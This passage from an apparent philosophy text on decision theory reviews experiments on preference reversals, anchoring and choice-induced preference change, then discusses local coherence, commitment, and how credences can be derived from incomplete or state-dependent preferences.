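The traveller can stick with the preference that her first choice expressed only if the preference outlasts the choice. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found that people often state different preferences when asked in a different way, which suggests that they form some preferences on the spot. These findings don't settle whether people are being irrational. Forming a new preference is also different from contradicting an existing one, and for most of the experiments, we need further argument to determine which of these people did.

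### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected people to attend mainly to the probabilities when choosing between bets and mainly to the payoffs when pricing them. The same person might then choose the safe bet but ask a higher price for the long shot.

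In their first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. These are the percentages of all responses:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5 | 42.5 |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1 | 45.9 |

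When students had chosen the safe bet, they asked a higher price for the long shot 83 per cent of the time, but when they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time.

Random errors cannot explain this pattern. Suppose that a response comes from a true preference for the safe bet with probability p, and that students misreport their preferences at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The error rates then cancel out of the following calculation from the table:

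p(1 − p) = (0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.085 + 0.459 − 0.425 − 0.031) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when p is one half, so no error rates fit the data. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals well either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students who chose the safe bet and then reversed had rated their preference at 3.1 on average, as high as the rating from those who did not reverse.

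In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. They made every decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then tried to talk these eleven out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after he showed them how he could sell them the long shot, swap it for the safe bet and buy the safe bet back for less. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt.

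Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and 44 volunteers played with their own money. When players chose the safe bet from a favourable pair, they priced the long shot higher 81 per cent of the time. The game also included pairs of bets that lose money on average. When players chose the long shot from one of these pairs, they offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safe bet 76 per cent of the time. Players are therefore unlikely to have asked high prices for the favourable long shots simply because they enjoyed playing them, since they would not then have paid extra to avoid the unfavourable ones.

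Economists were suspicious of these findings, and Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They paid some students a fixed fee and let others play the bets for money. Real money made little difference to how often students chose the safe bet and then reversed their preference. These reversals made up about 27 per cent of all choices in the fixed-fee group and 25 per cent in the group playing for money. As a share of safe-bet choices alone, they rose from 56 per cent to 70 per cent with money at stake, but students playing for money also chose the safe bet less often.

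Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, explain that reversals occur because people give more weight to payoffs when they price bets than when they choose between them. A price and a prize are both sums of money, so someone pricing a bet can start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds. People who do this tend to adjust too little, and the long shot needs the larger adjustment.

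If that is what happens, some reversals look more like miscalculations than newly formed preferences. One student asked a little under half the prize for a bet with only 7 chances in 36 of winning. When the experimenter pointed this out, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic write that such strategies can do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", so they did not conclude that people have no underlying values. But another student explained that the long shot's value to him had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything, and it is harder to say which of his two answers was the mistake.

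### Higher pay or longer holidays

The bets involve probabilities, which people find hard to handle, but preference reversals also arise without probabilities. Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) studied such reversals in *Goal-based construction of preferences*. Brian Kim describes one of their tasks in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*. Students compared job offers that differed only in salary and holidays. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and Job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. Most students chose Job B.

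Later, they saw Job A again next to a job with 5 days of holiday and no stated salary, and filled in the salary that would make the two jobs equally attractive. Anyone who prefers Job B should name less than $36,500, because a job with 5 days and that salary would simply be Job B. Most students named more. Someone who wrote $38,000, for example, rated Job A as highly as a job plainly better than Job B.

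Fischer and colleagues suggest that the two tasks have different goals. Choosing requires people to find a difference between the options, so they give more weight to whatever matters most to them, such as salary. Filling in the missing number requires them to make the options equal, so they weigh salary and holidays more evenly. Kim quotes Fischer and colleagues as saying that people "construct preferences as they are needed". This is close to the wording of the as-needed view, but Fischer and colleagues are describing how people behave, not defending it.

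### Prices from a social security number

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested how arbitrary a valuation can be in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of her social security number as a price in dollars. Knowing she might have to buy, she then said whether she would buy each product at that price, and afterward stated the most she would pay for it.

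Students whose digits were above the median offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The students seem to have had clear views about which product was worth more, but not about how much money any product was worth.

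If these numbers are typical, consistency is poor evidence that someone already had a preference. A student who started from a high number would name high prices for everything, and her prices would be as consistent with each other as anyone's. Later results are mixed. Bergman and colleagues found the effect again in 2010, though it was weaker among people who did better on tests of cognitive ability. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods in 2012, and none for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and got a much smaller effect. So an irrelevant number can influence what people offer, but these results don't justify assuming that it usually triples the offer.

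### Does choosing make people like what they chose?

If the traveller takes the Lisbon ticket, she may come to like Lisbon more because she took it. The psychologist Jack Brehm tested this idea in 1956. People rated some objects, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them all again. They usually rated the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. For half a century, psychologists took this "spreading" of the ratings as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

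Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that spreading could occur even if no preference changed. Someone might rate one poster 7 and another 5 on average, with ratings that vary with her mood. If she happens to rate both 6 at first, she will probably still choose the one she likes more, and her most likely ratings the next time are 7 and 5. The gap has grown by two points, but only because her choice reflected a preference that her first ratings didn't show.

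Researchers can control for this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Their choices reveal as much about their tastes but cannot have affected either rating. If the ratings of chosen and rejected options move further apart among people who choose between the two ratings than in this group, the choice must have made a difference. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined the results of studies free of the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

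Other designs avoid the problem by ensuring that the choice can't reveal a preference. In a blind choice, people pick without knowing which option is which, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi note in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that spreading still occurs. They also show that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though part of the result can be saved. Johansson et al. (2013) used choice blindness, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly hands them the other as if they had chosen it. People were later more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated them as more attractive.

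So choosing does seem to affect what people like. Each choice among headsets may have strengthened the preference it expressed, which would be another explanation of why the participants became more consistent from one menu to the next. The same effect makes it a little easier for the traveller to stick to Lisbon once she has taken the ticket. But people's preferences shift even when they are wrong about what they chose, so the shift does not show that they have found a good reason for the new preference.

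### Preferences that experience uncovers

Charles Plott, who had failed to discredit the psychologists in 1979, suggested instead in 1996 that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. When people first face an unfamiliar task, their choices are impulsive and partly random. With incentives, repetition and feedback, they act more systematically on their own preferences. Eventually they also take into account that others are acting on theirs. On this account, people in most of the experiments above were still at the first stage.

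Some evidence supports this. According to Collins and James (2015), preference reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's variations, but in 1996 James Cox and David Grether reduced them by having people price bets repeatedly in markets. Kim mentions an experiment by Chu and Chu in which reversals disappeared when the experimenters put people through trades that cost them money.

These results show that people can learn to be consistent, but Plott's hypothesis also requires that they were discovering preferences they already had. Testing that would require starting people off with different questions or different arbitrary numbers and seeing whether experience leads them to the same preferences. If they all became consistent but ended up with different preferences, it would be more natural to say that they had constructed them. Repeated markets are also an imperfect test, because a bidder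 sees what others pay and may adjust her own price towards theirs.

The hypothesis is most plausible for choices that people make often, such as what to have for lunch. The traveller, by contrast, cannot live in each city for several trial years before deciding. Even if she could, the trials might change her tastes, and any preference that resulted would not be one she had at the beginning.

### Kim's argument for local coherence

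Kim uses this research to argue against the complete-in-advance view. He distinguishes the judgments someone uses in a particular decision from her background attitudes, the beliefs and desires that stay fairly stable from one decision to the next. Decision theorists usually assume that the judgments express the background attitudes. If so, showing that someone's judgments within a decision should be coherent is enough to show that all her beliefs and desires should be too. Reversals cast doubt on this assumption, so anyone who wants the wider requirement has to defend it some other way.

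One could add a norm that a person's preferences should be coherent across all her decisions. Kim imagines Steve, who prefers seafood to steak when planning his holiday but not when choosing lunch. A defender of the norm might say that all Steve's decisions are parts of one big decision about how to live, and that he should judge his options by the same standard throughout.

Kim replies that a decision can be about anything. A lottery prize might be a donkey in a blue hat, so Steve would need an attitude to owning one. To be ready for every possible decision, he would have to evaluate descriptions of how the world might be and what might happen to him, each detailed enough to answer every question he could ever ask. No human being can grasp such a description. Kim also appeals to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has to do what they are unable to do. Kim compares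 the requirement to asking people to rank dog whistles by how startling they sound. Telling them to keep their rankings transitive would be pointless, because they can't hear the whistles.

Kim thinks Steve could not grasp a complete description one piece at a time, because the value of the pieces depends on how they combine. Someone who can rank jobs by salary and by location may still not know how to rank them by both. She has to think about salary and location together, and a complete description would require her to think about everything together.

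Leaving out irrelevant things such as donkeys doesn't help enough, because almost anything could matter to how Steve spends a weekend, including the effects on his work, his family and people he has yet to meet. Kim quotes the philosopher Bengt Hansson, who wrote that a usable theory must let a gambler decide how to play one game without deciding his whole future.

Kim concludes that coherence applies first within a single decision, and only to what the person has counted as relevant to it. The person's goal for that decision determines what is relevant and how much it matters. For example, suppose a runner who has not trained properly values both finishing a marathon and her health. These values alone do not determine whether she should prefer finishing in pain to giving up while she still feels well. But if her goal is to finish without doing herself lasting damage, she should rank finishing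 with temporary pain first, giving up healthy second and finishing with permanent damage third. If her goal were to finish no matter what, finishing with permanent damage would rank above giving up. Kim assumes for simplicity that a goal ranks all the relevant outcomes against one another, but says that he could weaken this assumption.

### Does inability cancel an ideal?

A defender of the complete-in-advance view can again reply that the theory is about ideal agents. We might use an ideal to judge what counts as a mistake without requiring anyone to do the impossible, just as a teacher can correct a pupil's answer to a sum that was too hard for the pupil.

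Kim offers the example of the whistles to block this reply. A pupil who gets a sum wrong has given an answer, but someone who can't hear the whistles has no ranking for us to correct. If Steve has no judgments about complete descriptions of the world, he has none that could be incoherent. This is a good point, but it applies only where he has no judgments at all. The traveller has several preferences among cities, lotteries and sums of money, and they may conflict even though she has never thought about donkeys.

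Kim moves too quickly from coherence among the preferences someone has to preferences about everything. The extendability view requires only that existing preferences be coherent, and the traveller can check whether her few preferences could be extended to a complete ranking without grasping everything it would rank. Her inability to form every preference is a good reason to deny that she must have them all, but a much weaker reason to let her contradict herself.

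Kim could answer that even this modest check is harder than it looks, because people describe the same thing differently in different decisions. If Steve thinks of seafood as a holiday treat on one occasion and as a quick lunch on another, he must describe both in more detail before he can tell whether his preferences conflict. He needs more detail as he compares more decisions, but only enough to compare those decisions, which is far less than a complete description of the world. Kim also assumes Savage's framework, and the Jeffrey-Bolker framework would not require Steve to evaluate complete descriptions.

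### Wider coherence by degrees

Kim does not think that coherence within single decisions is enough. In one example, Steve must choose between two bets with the same average payout, one of which comes with a guaranteed flogging. If his only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them and still be coherent. That indifference is absurd, and Kim explains what is wrong with it at a level above the single decision.

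| Question | What has gone wrong if he fails | Kim's name for him |
|---|---|---|
| Do his preferences within this decision fit together and serve his goal? | His preferences make no sense | Unintelligible |
| Did he adopt a sensible goal for this decision? | He ignored something he cares about | Myopic |
| Does he have a coherent strategy for adopting goals across related decisions? | He reverses himself when the question changes | A flip-flopper |

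Steve passes the first test when he accepts the flogging but fails the second, because he would have included avoiding pain in his goal if he had stopped to think about it. In a milder case, Steve dresses for comfort and then meets the woman he has been longing for at work. He may reasonably regret what he is wearing, although it suited his goal that morning. On Kim's account, his regret makes sense only if a better goal would have led him to dress differently.

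One can always ask a further question about how to choose strategies. Kim doubts that rationality requires anyone to keep asking. Even if it did, some goals could end the regress by justifying themselves. Someone committed to being a good son, for instance, could cite that goal again when asked why he adopted it.

In his dissertation, *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) treats rationality as a matter of degree and compares it to competence rather than club membership. He connects this with progress. He thinks people have no coherent picture of an ideal world, so they cannot judge each action by how close it brings them to that world and must judge it by the goals they have adopted for particular decisions.

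### What forbids reversing oneself?

Kim suggests that the students with the job offers may have had different goals in the two tasks. A student might have aimed to save money when choosing and to keep travelling the world when filling in the salary. Neither decision would then be incoherent in itself, though the two together would show a poor strategy. Kim calls flip-floppers irrational "in some sense" but wonders whether it is reasonable to demand coherence across different decisions, and suspects that the answer depends on how the decisions are related.

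The job offers are a poor example of a justified change of goal. For Fischer and colleagues, the goals come from the task, which is to tell two offers apart or to make them equal. Having to make two offers equal gives nobody a reason to care more about holidays. If the student had learned between the tasks that her friends were planning a trip, the change would be easier to defend. Kim admits that the different goals may be hard to identify, and without independent evidence of them, one could excuse any reversal by inventing a goal to fit.

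Suppose that before anyone asks, the student would neither clearly accept nor clearly refuse ten more days of holiday in exchange for any amount of salary from $3,000 to $7,000. When she chooses Job B, she gives up ten days for $5,000. Her preferences allowed either choice. When she later writes $38,000 for the missing salary, she values the ten days at $6,500, which her initial preferences also allowed. But no completion of her preferences fits both answers, because the first ranks Job B above Job A and the second ranks Job A above Job B.

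On the as-needed view, she may form either preference but not hold both. She can, however, change her mind. If she drops her preference for Job B before filling in the salary, her preferences are consistent at every moment. The students in the experiment probably answered the second question without thinking about the first, rather than deliberately changing their minds. If so, their reversal was a failure to notice a conflict.

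But if she may drop a preference whenever it becomes inconvenient, consistency hardly constrains her. She could choose Job B in the morning, Job A at noon and Job B again in the evening, and pay for each change. Simon et al. (2008) raise the opposite worry. If a preference constructed for one decision lasts, it will limit a person's freedom in many later decisions that involve the same considerations, and they doubt that this is desirable. The student has some reason to share both worries. She formed her view about holidays because of one pair of offers, perhaps influenced by how the question was put, so it would be odd for that view to bind her for life. But while she is dealing with the same employer, changing her mind can cost her money, and she should at least remember what she has already said.

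The direction of her first answer is still just as arbitrary. The wording of the question may have led her to it, and wording is no better a reason than the digits of a social security number.

### Commitment

The philosopher Ruth Chang has an account of how someone can settle such a choice without its being merely arbitrary. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options may be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. If Lisbon and Kyoto are on a par for the traveller, more thinking won't reveal which is better, because neither is.

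Chang thinks that the traveller can then commit herself to one of the cities. If she commits to Kyoto because of its temples and gardens, she creates a new reason to go there, which together with her other reasons can make Kyoto the right choice for her. She could also just take a ticket without committing to anything, which Chang calls drifting. An observer may not be able to tell whether she committed or drifted.

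Chang holds that an act of will can create a reason only where the reasons that don't depend on the will don't settle the choice. Without this limit, someone could justify any bad decision by committing to it. With it, the traveller can't create a reason to prefer plain Lisbon to Lisbon plus $500 by committing to plain Lisbon. Some philosophers will doubt that willing creates reasons even within this limit. They could describe the commitment as only a decision about what to aim for, similar to one of Kim's goals.

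Commitment differs from the effects that psychologists have measured because the traveller knows what she is doing. The business students did not decide to let their social security numbers set their prices, and they would presumably have been embarrassed to learn that this had happened. The traveller could explain her choice of Kyoto by her commitment, and she could stand by that explanation after learning where her preference came from.

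It also gives her a reply to the charge that she honours sunk costs if she refuses to swap Kyoto for plain Lisbon after giving up Lisbon plus $500. If she has committed to Kyoto, she refuses because she now has more reason to go there, and she need not mention the $500. If she only drifted into taking the Kyoto ticket, she cannot give this reply and still needs a rule about options she has turned down. A commitment also doesn't help much if she can withdraw it as easily as she made it, since she could then commit to Kyoto for the first swap and to Lisbon for the second.

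Chang's view also offers a reply to the objection that a completion contradicts someone who has compared two things and concluded that neither is better. After committing to Kyoto, the traveller prefers it, but she can still believe that the cities were on a par before she committed. So she had no reason to form preferences in advance between cities she would never have to choose between, since there was no correct preference to discover and nothing yet to commit herself to.

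## What credences an agent has when its preferences are incomplete

A commitment can settle whether the traveller prefers Kyoto to Lisbon, but it should not affect how likely she thinks it is to rain tomorrow. Yet Savage's theorem derives her utilities and credences together, from one complete ranking. Neth (2023) argues in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* that if someone's preferences violate any of the axioms, the standard account gives her no credences at all. Neth's example is Alice, who has cyclic preferences among some complicated options. The traveller violates a different axiom, completeness, because she can't rank the two cities. The theorem therefore assigns her no credence in rain, even though she reads the forecast and packs an umbrella.

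It would be absurd to conclude that the agent has no opinion about the weather. We can avoid that conclusion by deriving credences from fewer preferences, or by denying that credences come from preferences.

### Staking a prize

Savage compares credences by asking where an agent would stake a prize. Suppose the traveller already has her Lisbon ticket and can win an extra $500, either if it rains tomorrow or if it snows. If she would rather stake the $500 on rain, she thinks rain is likelier than snow. Both bets leave her with either Lisbon plus $500 or plain Lisbon, so they differ only in how likely she is to win. If her credences in rain and snow are r and s, the bet on rain is better by

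(r − s) × (utility of Lisbon plus $500 − utility of Lisbon).

The second bracket is positive because she wants the money, so the whole expression is positive exactly when r is greater than s, however much she values the $500.

Coin tosses turn these comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different sequences. Suppose she doesn't care which sequence she stakes the prize on, and so thinks them all equally likely. Suppose also that she would rather stake it on rain than on a list of 307 sequences, but would rather stake it on a list of 308 than on rain. Her credence in rain is then between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or roughly 0.300 and 0.301. More tosses would narrow the range further. Neth compares this to the old definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, except that here the agent's attitudes determine which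 cases count as equally possible.

Frank Ramsey proposed a different method in 1926. It starts with a prize that the agent finds exactly as good as a gamble between a better prize and a worse one, and calculates her credence from the three utilities. If the middle prize were Kyoto, this would fail for the traveller, because she has no exact utility for Kyoto. Savage's comparisons require only two prizes that she ranks, without a middle prize or any utilities.

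Neth uses this to show how little of a complete ranking the credences require. In his theorem, the agent must rank all bets that have the same two prizes, and rank them transitively. He adds a few conditions on these bets:

- It makes no difference to her ranking of the events which pair of prizes she uses.
- She ranks getting the better prize for certain at least as high as a bet on it, and the bet at least as high as getting the worse prize for certain.
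- If she gains the same additional way of winning in both bets, her preference between them stays the same.
- She can divide the possibilities finely enough, as with the coin tosses.

An agent who meets these conditions has exactly one credence in each event. The conditions don't require the traveller to compare Lisbon with Kyoto. She can have a precise credence in rain even if she finds most of her other options incomparable, chooses as many people do between Allais's gambles, or has cyclic preferences among complicated options. Some real people may be like this. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, more than a third of the participants who were certain of their probability estimates still reported a gap in their preferences between gambles.

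Neth's result also explains how decision theory can give advice. Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow marbles, and Alice would rather stake a dollar on red than on black. She then has to choose between two tickets that both pay $2 for a yellow marble. The first also pays $1 for red, and the second also pays $1 for black. Since she thinks red is more likely than black, we can tell her to take the first ticket, even if she was inclined to take the second. On the standard account, if she had a settled preference for the second, she would have no credences to base the advice on.

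### When the gap is in her beliefs

Suppose now that the traveller can bet $500 on rain in Lisbon or on rain in Kyoto, on the same day next May. She has no preference between the bets, and still has none if the Lisbon bet gains an extra way to win, a spinner with a 1 per cent chance. By the small-improvement test, her preferences have a gap. Because the prize is the same in both bets, the gap comes from her beliefs and not from her attitude to the prize. On Savage's definition, she doesn't think rain is likelier in Lisbon, likelier in Kyoto, or equally likely in both.

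Neth recognises that such gaps may be reasonable. Someone might have some idea how likely life on Mars is and how likely rain is tomorrow, but no idea which is likelier. He sets such people aside because he wants to explain how partly irrational people can have precise credences. This limits how much his theorem helps critics of completeness. The traveller no longer has to rank cities, careers or ways of spending a Saturday, but she must be able to compare the likelihood of any two events in an infinite domain, including events she has never thought about.

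### Unsettled tastes, unsettled beliefs, or both

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, distinguish two sources of gaps in an agent's preferences, "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes". If only her tastes are unsettled, she has one credence function and a set of utility functions, and if only her beliefs are unsettled, she has a set of credence functions and one utility function. If both are unsettled, we can represent her by a set of pairs, each containing a credence function and a utility function. As before, she has a gap between two acts when members of the set rank them in opposite orders.

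Suppose someone offers the traveller a ticket that sends her to Kyoto if it rains tomorrow and leaves her at home otherwise. Since a year at home has utility 0 on her scale, the ticket's value is her credence in rain multiplied by her utility for Kyoto.

| What is unsettled | Credence in rain | Utility of Kyoto | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.18 to 0.24 |
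| Beliefs | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.7 | about 0.18 to 0.23 |
| Both, in linked pairs | 0.25 when Kyoto is 0.8; 0.33 when Kyoto is 0.6 | 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.2 |

(Here 0.33 stands for exactly one third.)

She has a gap between the ticket and a 20 per cent chance of the top prize whether only her tastes or only her beliefs are unsettled. We can't tell from this comparison which are unsettled, but we can by asking about other options. If only her tastes are unsettled, she has a gap between Kyoto for certain and a 70 per cent chance of the top prize, but she can compare staking $500 on rain with staking it on any spinner. If only her beliefs are unsettled, she finds Kyoto exactly as good as the 70 per cent chance, but has a gap between staking $500 on rain and staking it on a spinner that wins 30 per cent of the time.

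Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, developed the model in which only beliefs are unsettled. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley recounts that Knight used uncertainty to explain profit, since he thought the function of an entrepreneur is to take on investments whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. Knight's distinction fits a set of credences better than a set of utilities, because an entrepreneur may know exactly what she wants and still be unable to say how likely a new product is to sell. Bewley also assumes that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative.

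Ok and colleagues give axioms for the model in which only tastes are unsettled. They also show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness picks out the agents who fit either that model or the one in which only beliefs are unsettled. In the 1990s, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane studied the more general case, in which both can be unsettled, using sets of credence-utility pairs. Galaabaatar and Karni's *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (2013) gave axioms for agents with incomplete beliefs and tastes, and new axioms for both narrower models.

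A set of pairs can contain more information than a set of credences together with a set of utilities, as the last row of the table shows. Neither her credence in rain nor her utility for Kyoto is settled, but the ticket is worth 0.2 on both pairs (0.25 × 0.8 and 1/3 × 0.6). She is therefore indifferent between the ticket and a 20 per cent chance of the top prize. If we recorded the credences and utilities separately, we would have to allow every combination. The ticket could then be worth as little as 0.15 or as much as about 0.27, and we would wrongly conclude that her preferences have a gap here.

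We should expect such links if people form preferences as they need them. The traveller may have considered the ticket as a whole and decided that it was about as good as the 20 per cent chance, without asking how much of its value came from the likelihood of rain and how much from the attractions of Kyoto. If she later becomes more confident of rain without learning anything new about the weather, she must lower her utility for Kyoto or give up that earlier judgment.

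When only the traveller's utilities were unsettled, one could complete her preferences by averaging the utility functions in her set. This can fail when credences and utilities are linked in pairs. Averaging the two pairs in the table gives a credence of about 0.29 and a utility of 0.7, so the ticket is worth about 0.204. Someone with these numbers would prefer the ticket to the 20 per cent chance, whereas the traveller is indifferent. Nau notes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that sets of credence-utility pairs, unlike sets of utilities, typically do not contain the averages of their members.

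One could instead average the products of credence and utility. This preserves her indifference, but it implies that a year in Kyoto is worth about 0.69 to her if it rains tomorrow and 0.71 if it doesn't, although tomorrow's weather at home has nothing to do with how good that year would be. As *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* explains, dividing such mixed evaluations into separate credences and utilities requires additional axioms of state independence.

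### A farmer's bets on drought

State independence means that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. When this is false, we may be unable to infer an agent's credences from her preferences, even if those preferences are complete.

Suppose a farmer has credence 0.2 that there will be a drought. Her crops would fail, so a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in a drought as in a normal year. If it is worth 2 in a drought and 1 otherwise, a bet that pays $100 in a drought has expected utility 0.2 × 200 = 40, and a bet that pays $100 in a normal year has 0.8 × 100 = 80. She ranks every bet for money, without exception. Here are three ways to describe her ranking:

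| Credence in drought | Value of a dollar in a drought | Value of a dollar in a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In each row, the credence in drought times the value of a dollar in a drought is 0.4, and for a normal year the product is 0.8. The expected utility of a bet depends only on these products, so all three rows fit all her preferences. Savage would select the second row because he treats money as worth the same in every state. She would be just as happy to stake $100 on a spinner with a one in three chance as on drought, so he would conclude that her credence is 1/3, when it is actually 1/5. Baccelli (2017) calls the attempt to identify people's beliefs from their bets "the betting approach" and considers what it can achieve when utility depends on the state.

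The person who valued umbrellas more in the rain could discover a similar problem by considering bets for money, so she violates Neth's condition that the choice of prizes makes no difference. The farmer satisfies the condition as long as drought changes the value of all her prizes in the same proportion, so her preferences don't show that the method has gone wrong.

A defender of Savage could treat "$100 after a failed harvest" and "$100 after a good harvest" as different consequences, each with a fixed utility. But Savage needs a constant act for each consequence, so the farmer would have to rank an act that gives her a failed harvest and $100 even in a normal year, and another that gives her a good harvest and $100 even in a drought. The complete ranking was implausible because it included impossible acts like these.

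We could also ask the farmer how likely she thinks a drought is, or look at the rainfall records she has been reading. That seems the sensible way to find out, but it relies on evidence other than her preferences. According to Neth's theorem, an agent can have precise credences without complete preferences. The farmer's case shows that we may be unable to work out someone's credences even when their preferences are complete.

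### Half as likely and twice as bad

The Jeffrey-Bolker framework avoids Savage's impossible acts, but it makes credences and utilities even harder to separate. For example, two people might wonder whether next summer will be sunny, mild or wet.

| | Sunny | Mild | Wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ana's utility | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Ben's credence | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ben's utility | 2.4 | 0 | −6 |

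Ben thinks a wet summer is half as likely and twice as bad as Ana does. By the averaging formula, "mild or wet" has utility −1.2/0.7, or about −1.7, for Ana and −1.2/0.5 = −2.4 for Ben. "Sunny or mild" has utility 2 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben. Both rank "sunny" first, then "sunny or mild", "mild", "mild or wet", and finally "wet". "Sunny or wet" has utility 0 for both, the same as "mild" and "sunny, mild or wet". Their rankings are therefore identical and complete, though Ana thinks a wet summer is more likely than a sunny one and Ben thinks the opposite.

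Ana and Ben can have the same ranking but different credences however finely we divide the summers, not just when there are three possibilities. If a proposition has utility U for Ana, we can give it utility U/(1 + U/6) for Ben, and multiply Ana's credence in it by 1 + U/6 to get his. Ben's utilities then obey the averaging formula and come in the same order as Ana's, provided that nothing has a utility of −6 or less for her. This is why such rankings usually determine credences only if utilities have no upper or lower limit.

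The ranking does fix some comparisons. If two propositions are equally good for Ana, the formula changes her credences in them by the same factor, so Ben must agree with her about which is likelier. Ana and Ben both give credence 0.3 to a mild summer and 0.7 to "sunny or wet". But they can disagree about whether a sunny summer is likelier than a wet one, because the two are not equally good. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) points out that credence functions that fit the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory may disagree in this way.

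In Savage's framework, we could ask Ana what she would stake $500 on. The closest proposition in the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is something like "it is sunny and I win $500, or it isn't and I don't". Its utility also depends on how much she likes sunshine and how likely she thinks she is to win money in a sunny summer. In 2007, the philosopher Richard Bradley proved a related theorem that does yield unique credences by letting agents rank conditionals, such as "if it is sunny, I win $500", as well as ordinary propositions. This recovers something like Savage's bets, but the agent has more to rank.

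In Savage's framework, if two credence functions both fit someone's preferences but disagree about whether rain is likelier than snow, she has a gap between a bet on rain and a bet on snow (assuming the prizes are worth the same in every state). But Ana has no gaps, although many credence functions fit her ranking. So when someone's preferences don't settle her credences, we can't infer that she is undecided about anything.

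### Can credences come first?

The natural response to the case of Ana and Ben is that she really has credence 0.4 in a wet summer and he has 0.2, even though their preferences don't show it. On this view, the farmer likewise thinks the chance of drought is one in five, however she bets. Philosophers who say this must deny that having a credence is just having preferences of a certain kind.

Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that a representation theorem shows how we could describe someone, but not that the description is true. We could, for example, describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and then acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities while keeping his own preferences. The theorem would still assign Holmes his old credences, because it uses only his preferences.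 The mathematics doesn't rule out someone whose preferences fail to match their beliefs in this way.

They also object to singling out preference. Beliefs affect anger, fear and memory as well as choice, and these can interfere with one another. Someone may know that a cockroach is harmless and still leave the room rather than brush it off her desk. If we inferred her credences from her choice alone, we might conclude that she thought it was dangerous.

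Many philosophers nevertheless define credences largely by their connection to preferences, a position Elliott calls preference functionalism. On one version, which Patrick Maher developed from the work of David Lewis, we are correct to attribute credences and utilities to someone if they make better sense of her preferences than any alternative. On this account, there is no further fact about what she believes that the theorem leaves out. The view also doesn't need to assume that people maximise expected utility, since, as Elliott notes, there are representation theorems for theories that describe people's actual choices better.

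This is a reasonable reply to the bank machine example, since nobody needs to interpret the machine as having beliefs. It works less well for Ana and Ben, because the same credences and utilities fit both their rankings equally well. Lewis added that an interpretation should give people beliefs that suit their evidence. If the records show a drought every five years, that is a reason to attribute to the farmer a credence of 1/5 in a drought, but then her preferences alone no longer determine her credences.

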